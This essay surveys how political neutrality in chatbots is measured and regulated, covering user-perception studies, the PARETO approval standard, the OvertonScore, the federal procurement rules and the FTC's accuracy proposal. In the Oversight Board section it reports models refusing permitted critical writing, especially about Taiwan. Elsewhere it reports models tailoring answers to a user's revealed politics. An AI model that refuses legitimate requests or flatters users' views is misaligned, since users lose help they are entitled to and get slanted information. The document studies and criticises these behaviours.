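For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College, Andrew Hall and a third coauthor wrote more than two dozen political questions that people might put to a chatbot. They showed the answers to a nationally representative sample of 10,000 Americans, who judged whether each answer favoured Democrats or Republicans. An answer is neutral by this test if people don't see it as favouring either party. Users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant. Hall told the Washington Post that people preferred neutral answers even to ones that matched their own party.

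Judging neutrality by what people perceive takes the decision away from the companies, and perception matters if developers want neutral models so that people will trust them. But people can perceive a slant in a plain statement of fact. If many voters wrongly believed that their city had halved its police budget, the correct figure might seem to them like propaganda for one party. Stray and colleagues point out that a refusal can look perfectly neutral and still be useless.

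### The Washington Post's test

In June 2026, the Washington Post put the same questions to six newer models (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The Post limited each answer to 30 words, and a reporter marked whether it contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both. The Post also asked every question five times and had an AI model sort the extra answers. The model's labels matched the reporter's 98% of the time, and the share of answers in each category stayed fairly stable.

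The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the share of each model's answers that gave only left-leaning arguments: 80% for GPT-5.5, 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Gab's Arya, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini gave both sides in the other 93%. The test had so few questions that one answer changes a model's share by three or four percentage points, so the gap between Claude and Grok is negligible, but the 73-point gap between Gemini and GPT-5.5 is large.

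Google and OpenAI said they couldn't reproduce the one-sided answers. Anthropic replied that most people don't use Claude this way, and that Claude normally has more room for context. The limit may well have hurt some models, since a model that starts with its strongest argument can run out of words before it reaches the other side. But a balanced answer fits within the limit. "Supporters say crisis teams handle mental-health calls better than armed officers. Opponents say cuts would slow response times and could raise crime" takes 22 words, and Gemini gave similarly short, balanced answers to nearly every question.

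The results disagree mainly because Anthropic and the Post measured different things. A model that writes equally good essays for either side on request, but answers every plain question from the left, would get full marks for even-handedness on Anthropic's paired prompts and fail the Post's test. A model that gives balanced answers to plain questions, but on request writes three pages for the left and one line for the right, would get the opposite results. So Anthropic could be correct that Opus 4.7 treated 95% of pairs evenly, and the Post could also be correct that Opus 4.7's successor gave only left-leaning arguments 43% of the time.

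The Post also reached the models through their programming interfaces, with its own short system prompt, so Claude answered without the instructions about even-handedness that Anthropic adds on Claude.ai. Users there may therefore get more balanced answers than the Post did.

A model's average lean depends heavily on which topics the tester picks, and different questions can even reverse it. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports a study in which Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. The biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, as in the Post's test, but Grok's mostly leaned right. In the Post's test, Grok gave purely left-leaning answers more often than purely right-leaning ones, though on trans rights it took only the right-leaning side.

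Gemini's result also shows a weakness in scoring neutrality by counting sides. When asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources, Gemini was the only model to offer an argument in favour, that expansion could strengthen the American economy, and this counted toward its 93%. But international law forbids wars of conquest, and many people would rather have a chatbot that says no. The Decoder raises the same worry about topics where a right-leaning position conflicts with the scientific consensus or with human rights. A test that rewards presenting both sides of every question will reward false balance on some of them, unless someone first removes the questions on which neutrality would be a mistake.

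### A definition in eight clauses

A tester could try to settle such disputes by writing out a full definition of neutrality. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) did so in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* to compare Wikipedia with Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI writes with its model Grok and presents as a more neutral alternative. By their definition, a neutral article should present all significant viewpoints fairly and in proportion, avoid taking sides, use factual and unpersuasive language, separate facts from opinions, avoid exaggerating fringe views, avoid stating seriously contested claims as facts, avoid judgemental language, and keep an even tone.

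They gave this definition to four AI judges (Claude, Grok, Mistral and DeepSeek), which rated both encyclopedias' articles about 1,394 politicians on a five-point scale from strongly biased against to strongly biased in favour. Averaged over the judges, 39% of the ratings for Grokipedia indicated bias, compared with about 30% for Wikipedia. All four judges, including Grok, found more bias in Grokipedia. The researchers then compared the ratings with experts' scores for the politicians' parties. Grokipedia's articles favoured politicians on the economic right and were harsher on supporters of gay rights, whom Wikipedia's articles tended to favour.

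Even with a written definition, the judges disagreed on what counts as neutral. DeepSeek rated 90% of the Wikipedia articles neutral and Claude only 35%. That 55-percentage-point gap is about six times the average gap between the two encyclopedias. All four judges gave an article the same rating only 24% of the time, although they rarely disagreed about the direction of the bias. The definition leaves each judge to decide which viewpoints are "significant", which are "fringe", and which claims people contest "seriously".

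Vlahos and colleagues based their definition of neutrality on Wikipedia's own policy, which might seem to favour Wikipedia. To check, they removed the definition and had the judges rate 100 pairs of articles again. About 86% of the ratings stayed the same. This is reassuring about the wording of the prompt, but it also suggests that the definition's eight clauses had little effect and that each judge mostly applied an idea of neutrality it already had. That idea may also come partly from Wikipedia, since language models commonly learn from it. The researchers haven't yet compared the ratings with human ones. The ranking of the two encyclopedias is fairly believable, because even Grok's ratings supported it, but the percentages depend on the choice of judge.

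### Should a neutral model criticise all leaders equally?

In July 2026, Euronews' *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones* reported an Oversight Board study in which ten models were asked to write protest flyers and satirical limericks, and refused far more often when the target was a government that punishes criticism. The study is more complicated than the headline, which makes the models sound friendlier to autocrats than to democrats. Its free countries and territories included Chile, Japan and Taiwan, so the comparison wasn't really between the West and the rest of the world. The refusals also concerned criticism that a user had requested, and the pattern changed when the Oversight Board asked the models for their own opinions.

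The Board asked the models yes-or-no questions about whether a government or leader had done a good job, whether to support them, and whether there were good reasons to join a protest against them. The models declined to answer 41% of these questions for free and repressive places alike. When they answered, they were more likely to recommend supporting the governments of free places. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, never recommended supporting a repressive government, and nearly always mentioned human rights in its reasoning. But the models were less likely to say there were good reasons to protest against repressive governments, often because protesting there is dangerous.

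It would be a mistake to correct all of this by requiring equal criticism. When a user asks for a flyer, the criticism is the user's and the model only helps write it. Neutral treatment then means equal help, so a user who wants to mock the king of Thailand should get as good a limerick as one who wants to mock King Charles. By this standard, the gap in refusals is a fault, and so is the treatment of Taiwan, where people may criticise the government freely. Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of requests for critical material about Taiwan's leaders and institutions, compared with 47.5% for the other four free places.

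When the model gives its own assessment, equal treatment means judging every leader by the same criteria, so leaders with different records will get different verdicts. A ruler who jails journalists should rate lower on press freedom than one who doesn't. To criticize both equally, a model would have to omit some of what the first did or make up something about the second.

The criteria still aren't neutral between the governments. Llama's reasoning about the Chinese Communist Party weighed its repression against the hundreds of millions of people who had escaped poverty. The party's defenders would put most of the weight on the reduction in poverty, and judging mainly by civil liberties means rejecting their view. The Oversight Board applies international human rights law, which protects political criticism, and doesn't claim to be neutral about whether governments should punish critics.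 That seems right, but a developer that takes the same position should defend it as a commitment to human rights instead of calling it neutrality.

The answers about protests are harder to judge. Telling someone that she could be imprisoned for demonstrating in Riyadh is good advice, and a developer might include such warnings purely out of concern for users. But if thousands of people follow the advice, the government that threatens them gains, and it gains more the harsher its threats are. A developer committed to neutrality of effect would have to offset this, perhaps by encouraging people to take the risk. Few people would want a chatbot to do that. The model would do better to state the danger and the case for protesting separately, so that the warning about prison doesn't imply there is nothing to protest about.

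## Approval from opposing sides as the standard

People who disagree about police funding can still agree that an answer treated them both fairly. A developer could therefore show answers to people on each side and see which one both sides accept, without defining neutrality. Stray (2025) proposed this as the default for controversial questions in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*. He adapted the idea from Wikipedia, whose editors try to write articles that all the main parties to a dispute would accept as an accurate account of their own views.

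He calls the standard maximum equal approval. It selects the response that opposing groups approve of equally, among those where no group's approval can rise without another's falling. Equal approval alone would be too easy to achieve, since an answer that both sides dislike equally would meet it.

### How the standard selects an answer

Suppose two opposing groups, A and B, rate the possible answers to a prompt, and let $a(y)$ and $b(y)$ be the approval they give to answer $y$. An answer is on the Pareto frontier, $F$, if no other answer does better with one group and at least as well with the other. In simplified notation, the answer of maximum equal approval that Stray and colleagues define is

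$$y^* = \underset{y \in F}{\arg\min}\; f\big(a(y),\, b(y)\big).$$

Here $f$ measures how unequal the two scores are. The method discards every answer off the frontier, then picks the remaining one with the smallest $f$. The researchers mainly used the absolute difference, $|a(y) - b(y)|$. They also tried the ratio of the scores, and a rule that picks the answer whose lower score is highest. If an answer on the frontier has equal scores, all three rules pick it.

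In May 2026 they published a test of the standard on 20 disputed American policy issues, with a dataset called PARETO. For each issue they took ten prompts from Reddit posts, ranging from strongly for the policy to strongly against it. One of the neutral prompts on police funding was "What is your opinion on social workers replacing the police?" They collected eight answers to each of the 200 prompts, 1,600 in total, each limited to about 150 words. Five were the default responses of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer arguing for the policy, one against it, and a balanced one with a short paragraph for each side.

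The researchers recruited 7,434 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant gave their position on four issues, then read one answer on each issue and rated their agreement with seven statements about that answer, such as "I approve of this AI response". That produced 208,152 ratings. "Strongly disagree" counted as 0, "neither agree nor disagree" as 0.5, "agree" as 0.75 and "strongly agree" as 1. A score of 0.60 therefore means that the average rating was a bit less than halfway from "neither" to "agree", not that 60% of people approved.

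These are the average scores over all 20 issues for six of the eight kinds of answer:

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Gap | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.06 | Yes |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 | Yes |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 | No |
| GPT, written as a conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 | Yes |
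| GPT, written as a liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 | Yes |

Grok's answer has the same gap as the balanced answer, but both sides rated the balanced answer 0.08 higher, so Grok's is off the frontier. The default answers from Gemini (0.62 and 0.69) and Llama (0.59 and 0.70) are also off the frontier. The balanced answer wins because it has the smallest gap of the five that remain.

The study rightly makes this selection separately for each issue, because averages can hide opposite leans. Grok's default answers pleased liberals more on abortion and universal basic income, and conservatives more on deportation and transgender athletes. Much of its apparent evenness comes from these leans cancelling out. The balanced answer won on 12 of the 20 issues, and no other kind of answer won on more than three.

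Only one of the eight answers was designed to please both sides, so it isn't very surprising that it usually won. The result shows that a simple two-sided layout does better than the models' default answers, but some untested answer might do better still. The samples are also smaller than the total suggests, since about 186 people rated each kind of answer on each issue, or roughly 90 per side. A difference of a few hundredths on one issue could therefore be chance.

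### What balance costs each side

People most like an answer that argues for their own side. Each side's approval of the balanced answer was less than 10% lower on average, but the drop was much larger on some issues. Conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion, and liberals' fell by 14% on police funding. Stray and colleagues think these participants objected to any mention of the other side, since the balanced answers always gave both sides a paragraph. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". Even so, the best answers on vouchers scored 0.70 with both sides.

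Equal approval can require unequal treatment. Suppose an answer that gives both sides equal space scores 0.60 with people who are hard to please and 0.75 with their opponents. A second answer gives the first group two-thirds of the space and scores 0.66 with both. The second answer meets the standard better, so the side that is less willing to hear its opponents gets more room. Psychologists have repeatedly found a "hostile media effect", in which people with strong views see even-handed coverage as biased against them. If the effect is stronger on one side, equal approval will conflict with equal treatment. In PARETO, the balanced answer's average approval gap between the sides was only 0.01, so the problem isn't large across the 20 issues as a whole, but it could be on an issue like abortion.

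### Counting the views an answer includes

A developer could instead ask how many of the views that people hold appear in the answer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls this goal Overton pluralism, after the "Overton window" of views that a society treats as reasonable. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned it into a measure, the OvertonScore. For each question they compute

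$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of views the answer represents}}{\text{number of views in the window}}$$

and then average over the questions.

In the study, 1,208 Americans wrote short statements of opinion and voted on one another's. A program then identified the views by grouping people who had voted alike. Participants also rated from 1 to 5 how well each of eight models' answers represented their perspective, and a view counts as represented if its group's average rating is at least 4. The program found six views on gun control, so an answer that represents two of them scores 2/6, or 0.33. A weighted version of the score counts people instead of views. If 61% of people hold one of those two views and 5% hold the other, the weighted score is about 0.66.

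The models' average score was 0.39. On defunding the police, the program found 17 views, of which OpenAI's o4-mini represented 12 and Meta's Llama 3.3 only four. But only about 60 people answered each question, so each of the 17 views came from three or four people on average. With other settings, the program might have merged many of these views.

The two standards can give different results. Suppose half of residents oppose shifting any police funding, and the other half are split among four different ways of shifting it.

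| Answer | Approval, for shifting | Approval, against | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, with one view from each side | 0.70 | 0.70 | 2/5 |
| Long, with all five views | 0.62 | 0.60 | 5/5 |
| Only the four views for shifting | 0.74 | 0.45 | 4/5 |

Under maximum equal approval, the short answer wins. Ranked by coverage, the long answer comes first and the short one last, below a lopsided answer that leaves out half of the residents. The weighted version would put the short answer above the lopsided one, but the long answer would still win, even though both sides find it tiresome.

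Stray and colleagues slightly overstate their point in saying that the OvertonScore always improves when an answer includes more perspectives. Coverage depends on people's ratings, and adding a view to a 150-word answer may leave so little room for another that the people who hold it no longer feel represented. But Stray and colleagues are right that coverage includes no penalty for annoying a group that already feels represented.

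Across seven models, those that represented more views tended to be the ones that people in an earlier study had seen as more slanted (a correlation of −0.41). Seven models are too few to establish a general rule, but a bland answer could plausibly seem neutral while leaving out most views. Wide coverage may be better for someone new to the police debate, while someone who wants a short answer to show a neighbour who disagrees may prefer one that both sides approve of equally.

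### Fairness or comfort?

Approval may show only that people found an answer pleasant. Stray's original proposal guarded against this by asking whether the answer fairly represents a person's view among others, not whether it is the text they want. The main PARETO results use the statement "I approve of this AI response", which people can interpret either way. Participants also rated whether the answer was fair, whether it was biased against them, whether it included their view, and whether it summarised the issue well. These ratings rose and fell together, and the overall pattern was similar for each. The wording therefore made little difference, but the same would happen if people called any answer they liked "fair".

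When participants moved from an answer arguing for their own side to a balanced one, agreement that the answer was fair dropped by 2% or less. They apparently thought an argument for their own side was about as fair as an account of both. A single person's rating is therefore weak evidence of fairness. The standard is more reliable than its individual raters because it also includes ratings from their opponents, who rated the same one-sided answers below 0.5. It can work even if neither side is impartial, as long as each notices when the other gets special treatment.

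This protection disappears if the two sides see different answers. A model that tailored its answers to each user's apparent politics could give conservatives the conservative answer and liberals the liberal one. It would score 0.74 and 0.75, higher than the balanced answer and just as even. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) reports a related tendency in existing models, which cover fewer views once a user reveals what she believes. A developer who trains on approval should therefore have people on both sides rate the same text rather than rely on feedback from the person who asked.

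Participants' comments also suggest that tone matters a lot to them. In comments on balanced answers that people liked, 88% praised the respectful, neutral tone and 66% praised the balance, while only 13% mentioned accuracy. A calm tone is good in a political answer, but a model trained hard for approval might learn to soothe people without informing them.

### Who counts as a side

For each issue, Stray and colleagues chose one survey question with two possible positions. On gun control, they found three common questions and based theirs on one that sets control of gun ownership against gun rights. A gun owner who wants both background checks and broad rights has to pick a side. On police funding, people who want to keep the budget as it is are on the same side as people who want to raise it, because both oppose shifting money. If four-fifths of that side gave an answer 0.75 and the rest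 gave it 0.40, the average would be 0.68, and readers couldn't tell from that score that a fifth of the side had rated the answer much lower.

Defining sides by issue is still better than defining them by party, because most participants took the liberal position on some of their four issues and the conservative position on others. Opinions on labour unions and the death penalty also fitted the usual left-right divide poorly.

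For issues with more than two sides, Stray and colleagues suggest a method of grouping people that guarantees sizeable minorities representation. With $n$ people and $k$ sides, every sufficiently like-minded group of at least $n/k$ people is represented. If there are 1,000 residents and five sides, a group needs at least 200 people to be guaranteed representation. A group of 150 residents who want to abolish the police would have that guarantee only if $k$ were raised to at least seven.

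Including the abolitionists could make the answer worse for everyone else. Suppose one answer scores 0.70 with each of the two main sides and 0.20 with the abolitionists, while another scores 0.40 with all three. Both are on the frontier, because the abolitionists prefer the second. A rule that minimises the gap between the groups' scores picks the second answer, which every group rates below neutral. Stray and colleagues allow for other versions of $f$, including one that makes approval proportional to a group's size, but somebody has to choose which version to use.

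People outside the survey have no say. PARETO includes a question about mass deportation, but its participants were a paid online sample, and nobody made sure that it included people who might be deported. Another question is about whether teenagers should be allowed to work longer hours, but Prolific accepts only adults. In his earlier essay, Stray suggests that a position might deserve inclusion if many people hold it or if it is "consequential to many people". That could bring in both groups, but someone would first have to judge who is affected enough to count.

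### Equal weight for unequal groups

Suppose 90% of a city's residents oppose shifting police funding and 10% support it. One answer gets an approval score of 0.75 from opponents and 0.50 from supporters, and another gets 0.65 from both. The first has the higher average over all residents (0.725 against 0.65), but the second is better by the standard. In effect, the standard counts each supporter's approval nine times as much as each opponent's, and that weighting needs a defence.

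Stray and colleagues appeal to symmetry as a mark of fairness, and to Rawls's idea that people should choose principles without knowing their own place in society. Rawls's idea doesn't directly imply that each side should get equal weight. Someone who was equally likely to be any resident would expect to approve of the first answer more than the second. Rawls thought she should care most about avoiding the worst position, which would lead her to choose the second, but other philosophers disagree.

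They also consider the opposite complaint, which they associate with the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon, that treating unequal groups equally preserves the existing inequality. They reply that equal weight usually helps the weak, because smaller groups are often less powerful. They add that people dispute which side has more power, and that openly favouring one side would drive the other away. The point about size has exceptions, since opponents of higher taxes on the wealthy could be a minority in some places without being powerless. The argument about driving people away is stronger because it doesn't depend on which side is weak.

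Stray argues that even when a position seems too repugnant for equal weight, the equality is owed to the people who hold it, not to their ideas. He and his colleagues warn that factions excluded from democratic debate may turn against democracy, though they would still make exceptions, for example for incitement to imminent violence. A model can also describe a repugnant view accurately without making it attractive, but the people who hold that view may then not approve of the description.

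### When both sides approve of a falsehood

The definition of maximum equal approval doesn't require an answer to be true. Suppose people on both sides believe that their city spends half its budget on the police, but it actually spends a quarter. An answer with the correct figure might seem wrong to both sides. If both sides approved more of an otherwise identical answer with the false figure, the true answer would be off the frontier.

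Stray and colleagues limit their study to questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon emissions, and exclude factual questions, such as whether the climate is changing. But answers to value questions also contain many factual claims. After reading Gemini's answer on the minimum wage, one participant wrote that they hadn't realised raising it could also hurt people. Whether a rise hurts people, and how many, doesn't depend on anyone's approval.

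They also expect each side to object to misleading claims that help the other, which would push answers toward the truth. They cite evidence that political motives can improve crowd-sourced fact-checking, but leave the effect on chatbots to future research. This may well work for a falsehood that favours one side, but it won't work for a mistake that both sides share, because neither has a reason to object.

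The OvertonScore has a similar weakness. Poole-Dayan and colleagues count a view as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if "significant swaths of the population would agree". A falsehood can therefore qualify if enough people believe it, and *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* itself warns that a badly drawn Overton window can lead to false balance.

Editorial rules handle this better. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a test of neutrality based on rules written by senior experts. One rule requires a model to correct a loaded premise without overcorrecting, so the model should still give the correct share of the budget even if both sides dislike it. But this lets experts decide what counts as a false premise, and the test's designers don't claim that their definition of neutrality is the only one or the best.

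Stray and colleagues defend approval mainly on the grounds that it builds trust. They think neutrality exists to keep opposing sides willing to use the same source, which they prefer to separate sources for hostile groups. In PARETO, people who approved of an answer were also more likely to say they could trust the AI and would use it again, though they were judging it on a single answer. Trust is a good reason to seek approval when a question has no established answer. But if a chatbot gives the wrong figure for a police budget, more people will believe it if they trust the chatbot. A developer could avoid this by checking the facts first and letting the two sides choose only among answers that pass, but it would need a way to decide which facts are established.

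## Accuracy as the standard, and the government's claim to enforce it

Most users would probably name accuracy as the first standard a chatbot should meet. Someone who asks how much their city spends on the police wants the right figure, whether they would raise the budget or cut it. The figure is the same in either case, and they can look it up.

Accuracy also avoids the worst failure of the other three standards, each of which can lead a model to pass on a falsehood. The moral case for accuracy is that people act on what a chatbot tells them, so a developer that slants the facts for a good cause makes part of their decision for them without their knowledge.

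The US government has adopted accuracy as its standard for language models. It requires the models it buys to be truthful, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, has proposed to police the accuracy of the models everyone else uses. But accuracy cannot settle all the questions that this policy relies on it to settle.

### Facts, usage and values

Even a plain question of fact can be answered accurately in more than one way. Suppose a city's police budget falls from $200 million to $190 million in a year when prices rise by 4%. The city has cut police spending by 5%, or by almost 9% after inflation, and both figures are accurate. An answer can also mislead by omission, for example by listing true facts about slower response times and leaving out everything researchers have learned about crisis teams. No answer of readable length is complete,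 so somebody has to judge which facts are important, even if accuracy is taken to require completeness. How sure a model should be before it states something also depends on how bad the possible mistakes are, which is the argument from inductive risk again.

In a joint comment on the FTC's proposal, the advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) point out that in the strictest technical sense, a language model is accurate when its probabilities match those of the language it learned from. Suppose 70% of the web pages about the city's police claim that the council halved the budget. A model that is accurate in this sense will complete the sentence with "halved" about 70% of the time, even though the claim is false.

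Accuracy is least useful as a standard for questions about how things should be. Some philosophers think moral questions have true answers, but even they have no record to check those answers against. A developer that aims for accuracy can make sure its model gets the facts right about crisis teams and response times, but the developer still has to decide whether the model should offer a verdict on police funding and, if not, which positions it should describe.

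### Do truthful models lean left?

A developer might hope that training a model only to be truthful would also make it politically neutral. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues tested something close to this in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024). They trained reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, to score true statements above false ones. They started from base models of three sizes, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and used four collections of truths and falsehoods: facts drawn from Wikipedia, scientific facts, questions designed to draw out untruthful answers, and 4,000 very obvious statements written by other language models.

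The researchers then had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements. Each pair had one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic, similar in style and length. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and training dataset, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and the gap usually grew with model size. Three publicly available reward models, which other developers had trained on human preferences, also leaned left.

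Fulay and colleagues considered two explanations for the lean. One was that the collections contained political material, but it made up only about 2% of one and less than 1% of the others, and the researchers had removed what they found. The other was that false statements and right-leaning ones shared some habit of style, such as using "not" more often. The researchers tested this by training a very simple model that used only runs of up to three words. Style seemed a likely explanation for the collection of obvious statements but not for the other three, and the cause of the lean remained unknown.

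These results don't show that the left is right more often. The truth-trained models leaned left much more strongly on labor unions than on climate change, where science has far more to contribute, and they leaned right on taxes and the death penalty. Learning facts about chemistry can't have taught a model whether states should use the death penalty. The models may instead have learned during pre-training that carefully factual text tends to appear near left-leaning text. Another weakness is that GPT-3.5 wrote all the political statements and may have made the left-leaning ones more persuasive.

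These were small models by the standards of 2024, and reward models are not chatbots, so the result is now mainly of historical interest. But it illustrates how a developer could aim only for truth and still give a model an unintended political lean.

### What the government requires of the models it buys

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It covers language models that federal agencies buy, and its two "Unbiased AI Principles" combine accuracy with neutrality. That December, Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), issued memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, which restates both principles and tells agencies how to apply them (Vought, 2025).

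The first principle, truth-seeking, requires a model to be truthful when a user asks for factual information or analysis. It must prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate responses in favor of "ideological dogmas". Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in the outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or they are "readily accessible" to her. A model may therefore give a federal employee the best conservative case against a policy if she asks for it.

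Agencies have to ask every vendor for four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- a summary of the model, the system or its data, covering matters such as training, known risks and test scores
- materials that help people use the product properly
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

An agency that wants more assurance can ask about system prompts, content filters and any training done abroad. It can also ask for the vendor's own bias tests, and what changes the vendor made to comply with non-federal governments, which would include Colorado and the European Union. Vought advises agencies not to demand sensitive technical data such as a model's parameters.

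Vought gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. New contracts must include the requirements. Where practicable, agencies should also add them to existing contracts before any extension. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract. The memo doesn't bind national security systems, and it lapses in December 2027 unless OMB renews it.

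The memo doesn't set a score that a model has to reach or name a test it has to pass. Vendors largely choose their own measure of bias. One advantage of this flexibility is that OMB hasn't had to write an official answer to every political question. But two agencies could read the same documents and reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

The two principles can also conflict. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation note that the order lists ideas the administration objects to, including "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". Both terms are politically charged, but they also cover claims that researchers can investigate, such as whether employers treat identical résumés differently when the names suggest different races. If an official asks a model about this, truth-seeking requires a fair summary of the evidence. The government could reply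 that the order forbids teaching these ideas as dogma, not reporting evidence. That is a sensible reading, but a vendor with a large contract at stake may prefer that its model say as little as possible on the subject.

### What a test of intention misses

The ban on encoding judgments applies only to what developers do intentionally. This limit makes sense because training is imprecise and any large model will have some slant that nobody planned, so a ban on every slant would leave agencies with nothing to buy. It also seems fairer to blame a company only for what it meant to do.

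Many political leans in language models seem to arise by accident, from the raters, the example answers or, as in the study by Fulay and colleagues, an unknown cause. A slanted answer misinforms an official who reads it just as much whether or not anyone intended the slant.

Intention is also hard to determine when a company knows about a lean and does nothing. Suppose a developer finds in testing that its model favors shifting police funding, and releases it anyway to save time. The developer chose to leave the lean in place, though it didn't put it there on purpose. If that doesn't count as intentional, a developer can comply with the rule by not examining its model too closely. Correcting the lean, however, is clearly deliberate. The developer has to decide which positions deserve equal treatment, and a critic could call that decision an ideological judgment. The rule could therefore put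 a developer that corrects a lean at greater risk than one that ignores it.

The rest of the policy partly makes up for this. It requires models to be neutral tools, whatever their developers intended. Bias tests measure outputs, and the reporting system can also catch accidental slants. An agency that relied on these parts would judge the model's behavior, which is what affects users, but it would need a standard of neutral behavior that the memo doesn't supply.

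The exception for "readily accessible" judgments is just as open to interpretation, because Vought doesn't define the phrase. If a published document such as OpenAI's Model Spec is enough, a company could encode almost any judgment by describing it there. If the user has to see the judgment in the answer itself, very few would qualify.

### The FTC's argument about deception

The government has wide freedom to choose what it buys. Regulating what private companies sell to the public is a bigger step, and on July 1, 2026 the FTC proposed to take it. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would apply Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, to companies that steer their models. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, meaning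 something that would affect the consumer's choices. The FTC's reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. AI companies lead consumers to expect the best output that their systems can produce.
2. Consumers rely on this when they use the systems.
3. A company that steers its system toward some other aim, without making this clear, gives consumers something different from what they expect.
4. This can be deceptive, whatever the company's motive.
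5. A state law that requires such steering conflicts with Section 5, so federal law overrides it.

To support its opening premise, the FTC quotes advertising by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, such as "Meet your thinking partner". It also argues that people who ask a chatbot for something usually want the truth even if they don't say so, and its draft calls truth and accuracy "in many cases implicit objectives" (quoted in TechFreedom, 2026). As evidence that consumers rely on AI outputs, it cites a report that they accept them without checking more than 90% of the time. The FTC's main example of steering is a company that secretly trains its model to distort answers to factual questions in order to correct "historical injustices" (Arnold & Porter, *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption*, 2026).

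The FTC excuses hallucinations, the false statements that models make up. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) explains that the agency attributes these to limits of technology and resources, not to design. The distinction is reasonable as a matter of blame, but it means that the proposal is really about steering. A company could sell a model that often gets police budgets wrong and be safe, as long as it didn't exaggerate the model's reliability. A company whose model is nearly always right could be in trouble over a few answers that it shaded on purpose. (The FTC treats the company's motive as irrelevant, but it still asks whether the company meant to steer the model.)

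A company can avoid liability by telling consumers what its model is designed to do. The disclosure would have to be prominent and persistent enough to change what people expect, so a line in the terms of service wouldn't be enough. The FTC also exempts steering a model away from speech that the First Amendment doesn't protect, as well as limits that companies impose for cybersecurity.

Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, agrees that AI companies have no exemption from the law, that good motives don't excuse deception and that fine print doesn't cure it. But Sayyed, who directed the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to January 2021, thinks the FTC has assumed the facts it most needs to prove. He considers "Meet your thinking partner" the sort of vague boast that the law normally ignores. The figure about fact-checking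 shows that people rely on chatbots, but not what they believe about how companies train them. People might expect a system that weighs accuracy against safety, legality and tone, and the FTC concedes that pursuing several objectives will often be consistent with what consumers expect. Sayyed wants surveys or similar evidence for each company.

The FTC's best answer is that some promises are much more specific than the slogans. When OpenAI promises a ChatGPT without political bias, for example, the claim is clear without a survey. This answer works well against a company that has made such a promise, but it doesn't support a single implied promise that covers the whole industry.

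There is no sign that the FTC has adopted a final version of its proposed statement since the comment period closed on July 31, 2026. In Executive Order 14365 of December 11, 2025, President Trump ordered the FTC to issue a statement, and Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* reports that he gave it 90 days. The FTC took more than six months and then asked for comments instead of issuing a final text. When the FTC (2026) announced the draft, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, spoke of a "final policy" still to come. Even a final statement would only explain how the agency interprets existing law, and the agency would still have to prove each case.

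### Colorado's law

The FTC cites Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 as a state law that induces deception. Tech Policy Press notes that the act never expressly required companies to build ideological bias into their models, although Executive Order 14365 alleged that it did. The act required measures against "algorithmic discrimination", such as an automated system unfairly rejecting loan applicants of one race. The FTC worries that a company might make its outputs less accurate to avoid liability for disparate impact, meaning a worse result for one group, even if unintended.

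Reports conflict about whether this law is in force. On June 8, 2026, Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30* (2026) still gave June 30 as the effective date. A day later, LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reported that the state had repealed the act on May 14 and replaced it with SB 26-189, which companies must comply with from January 1, 2027. Later coverage supports LawFuel. In July, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) described the rules as already repealed, and *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) gives the same January date for the new law.

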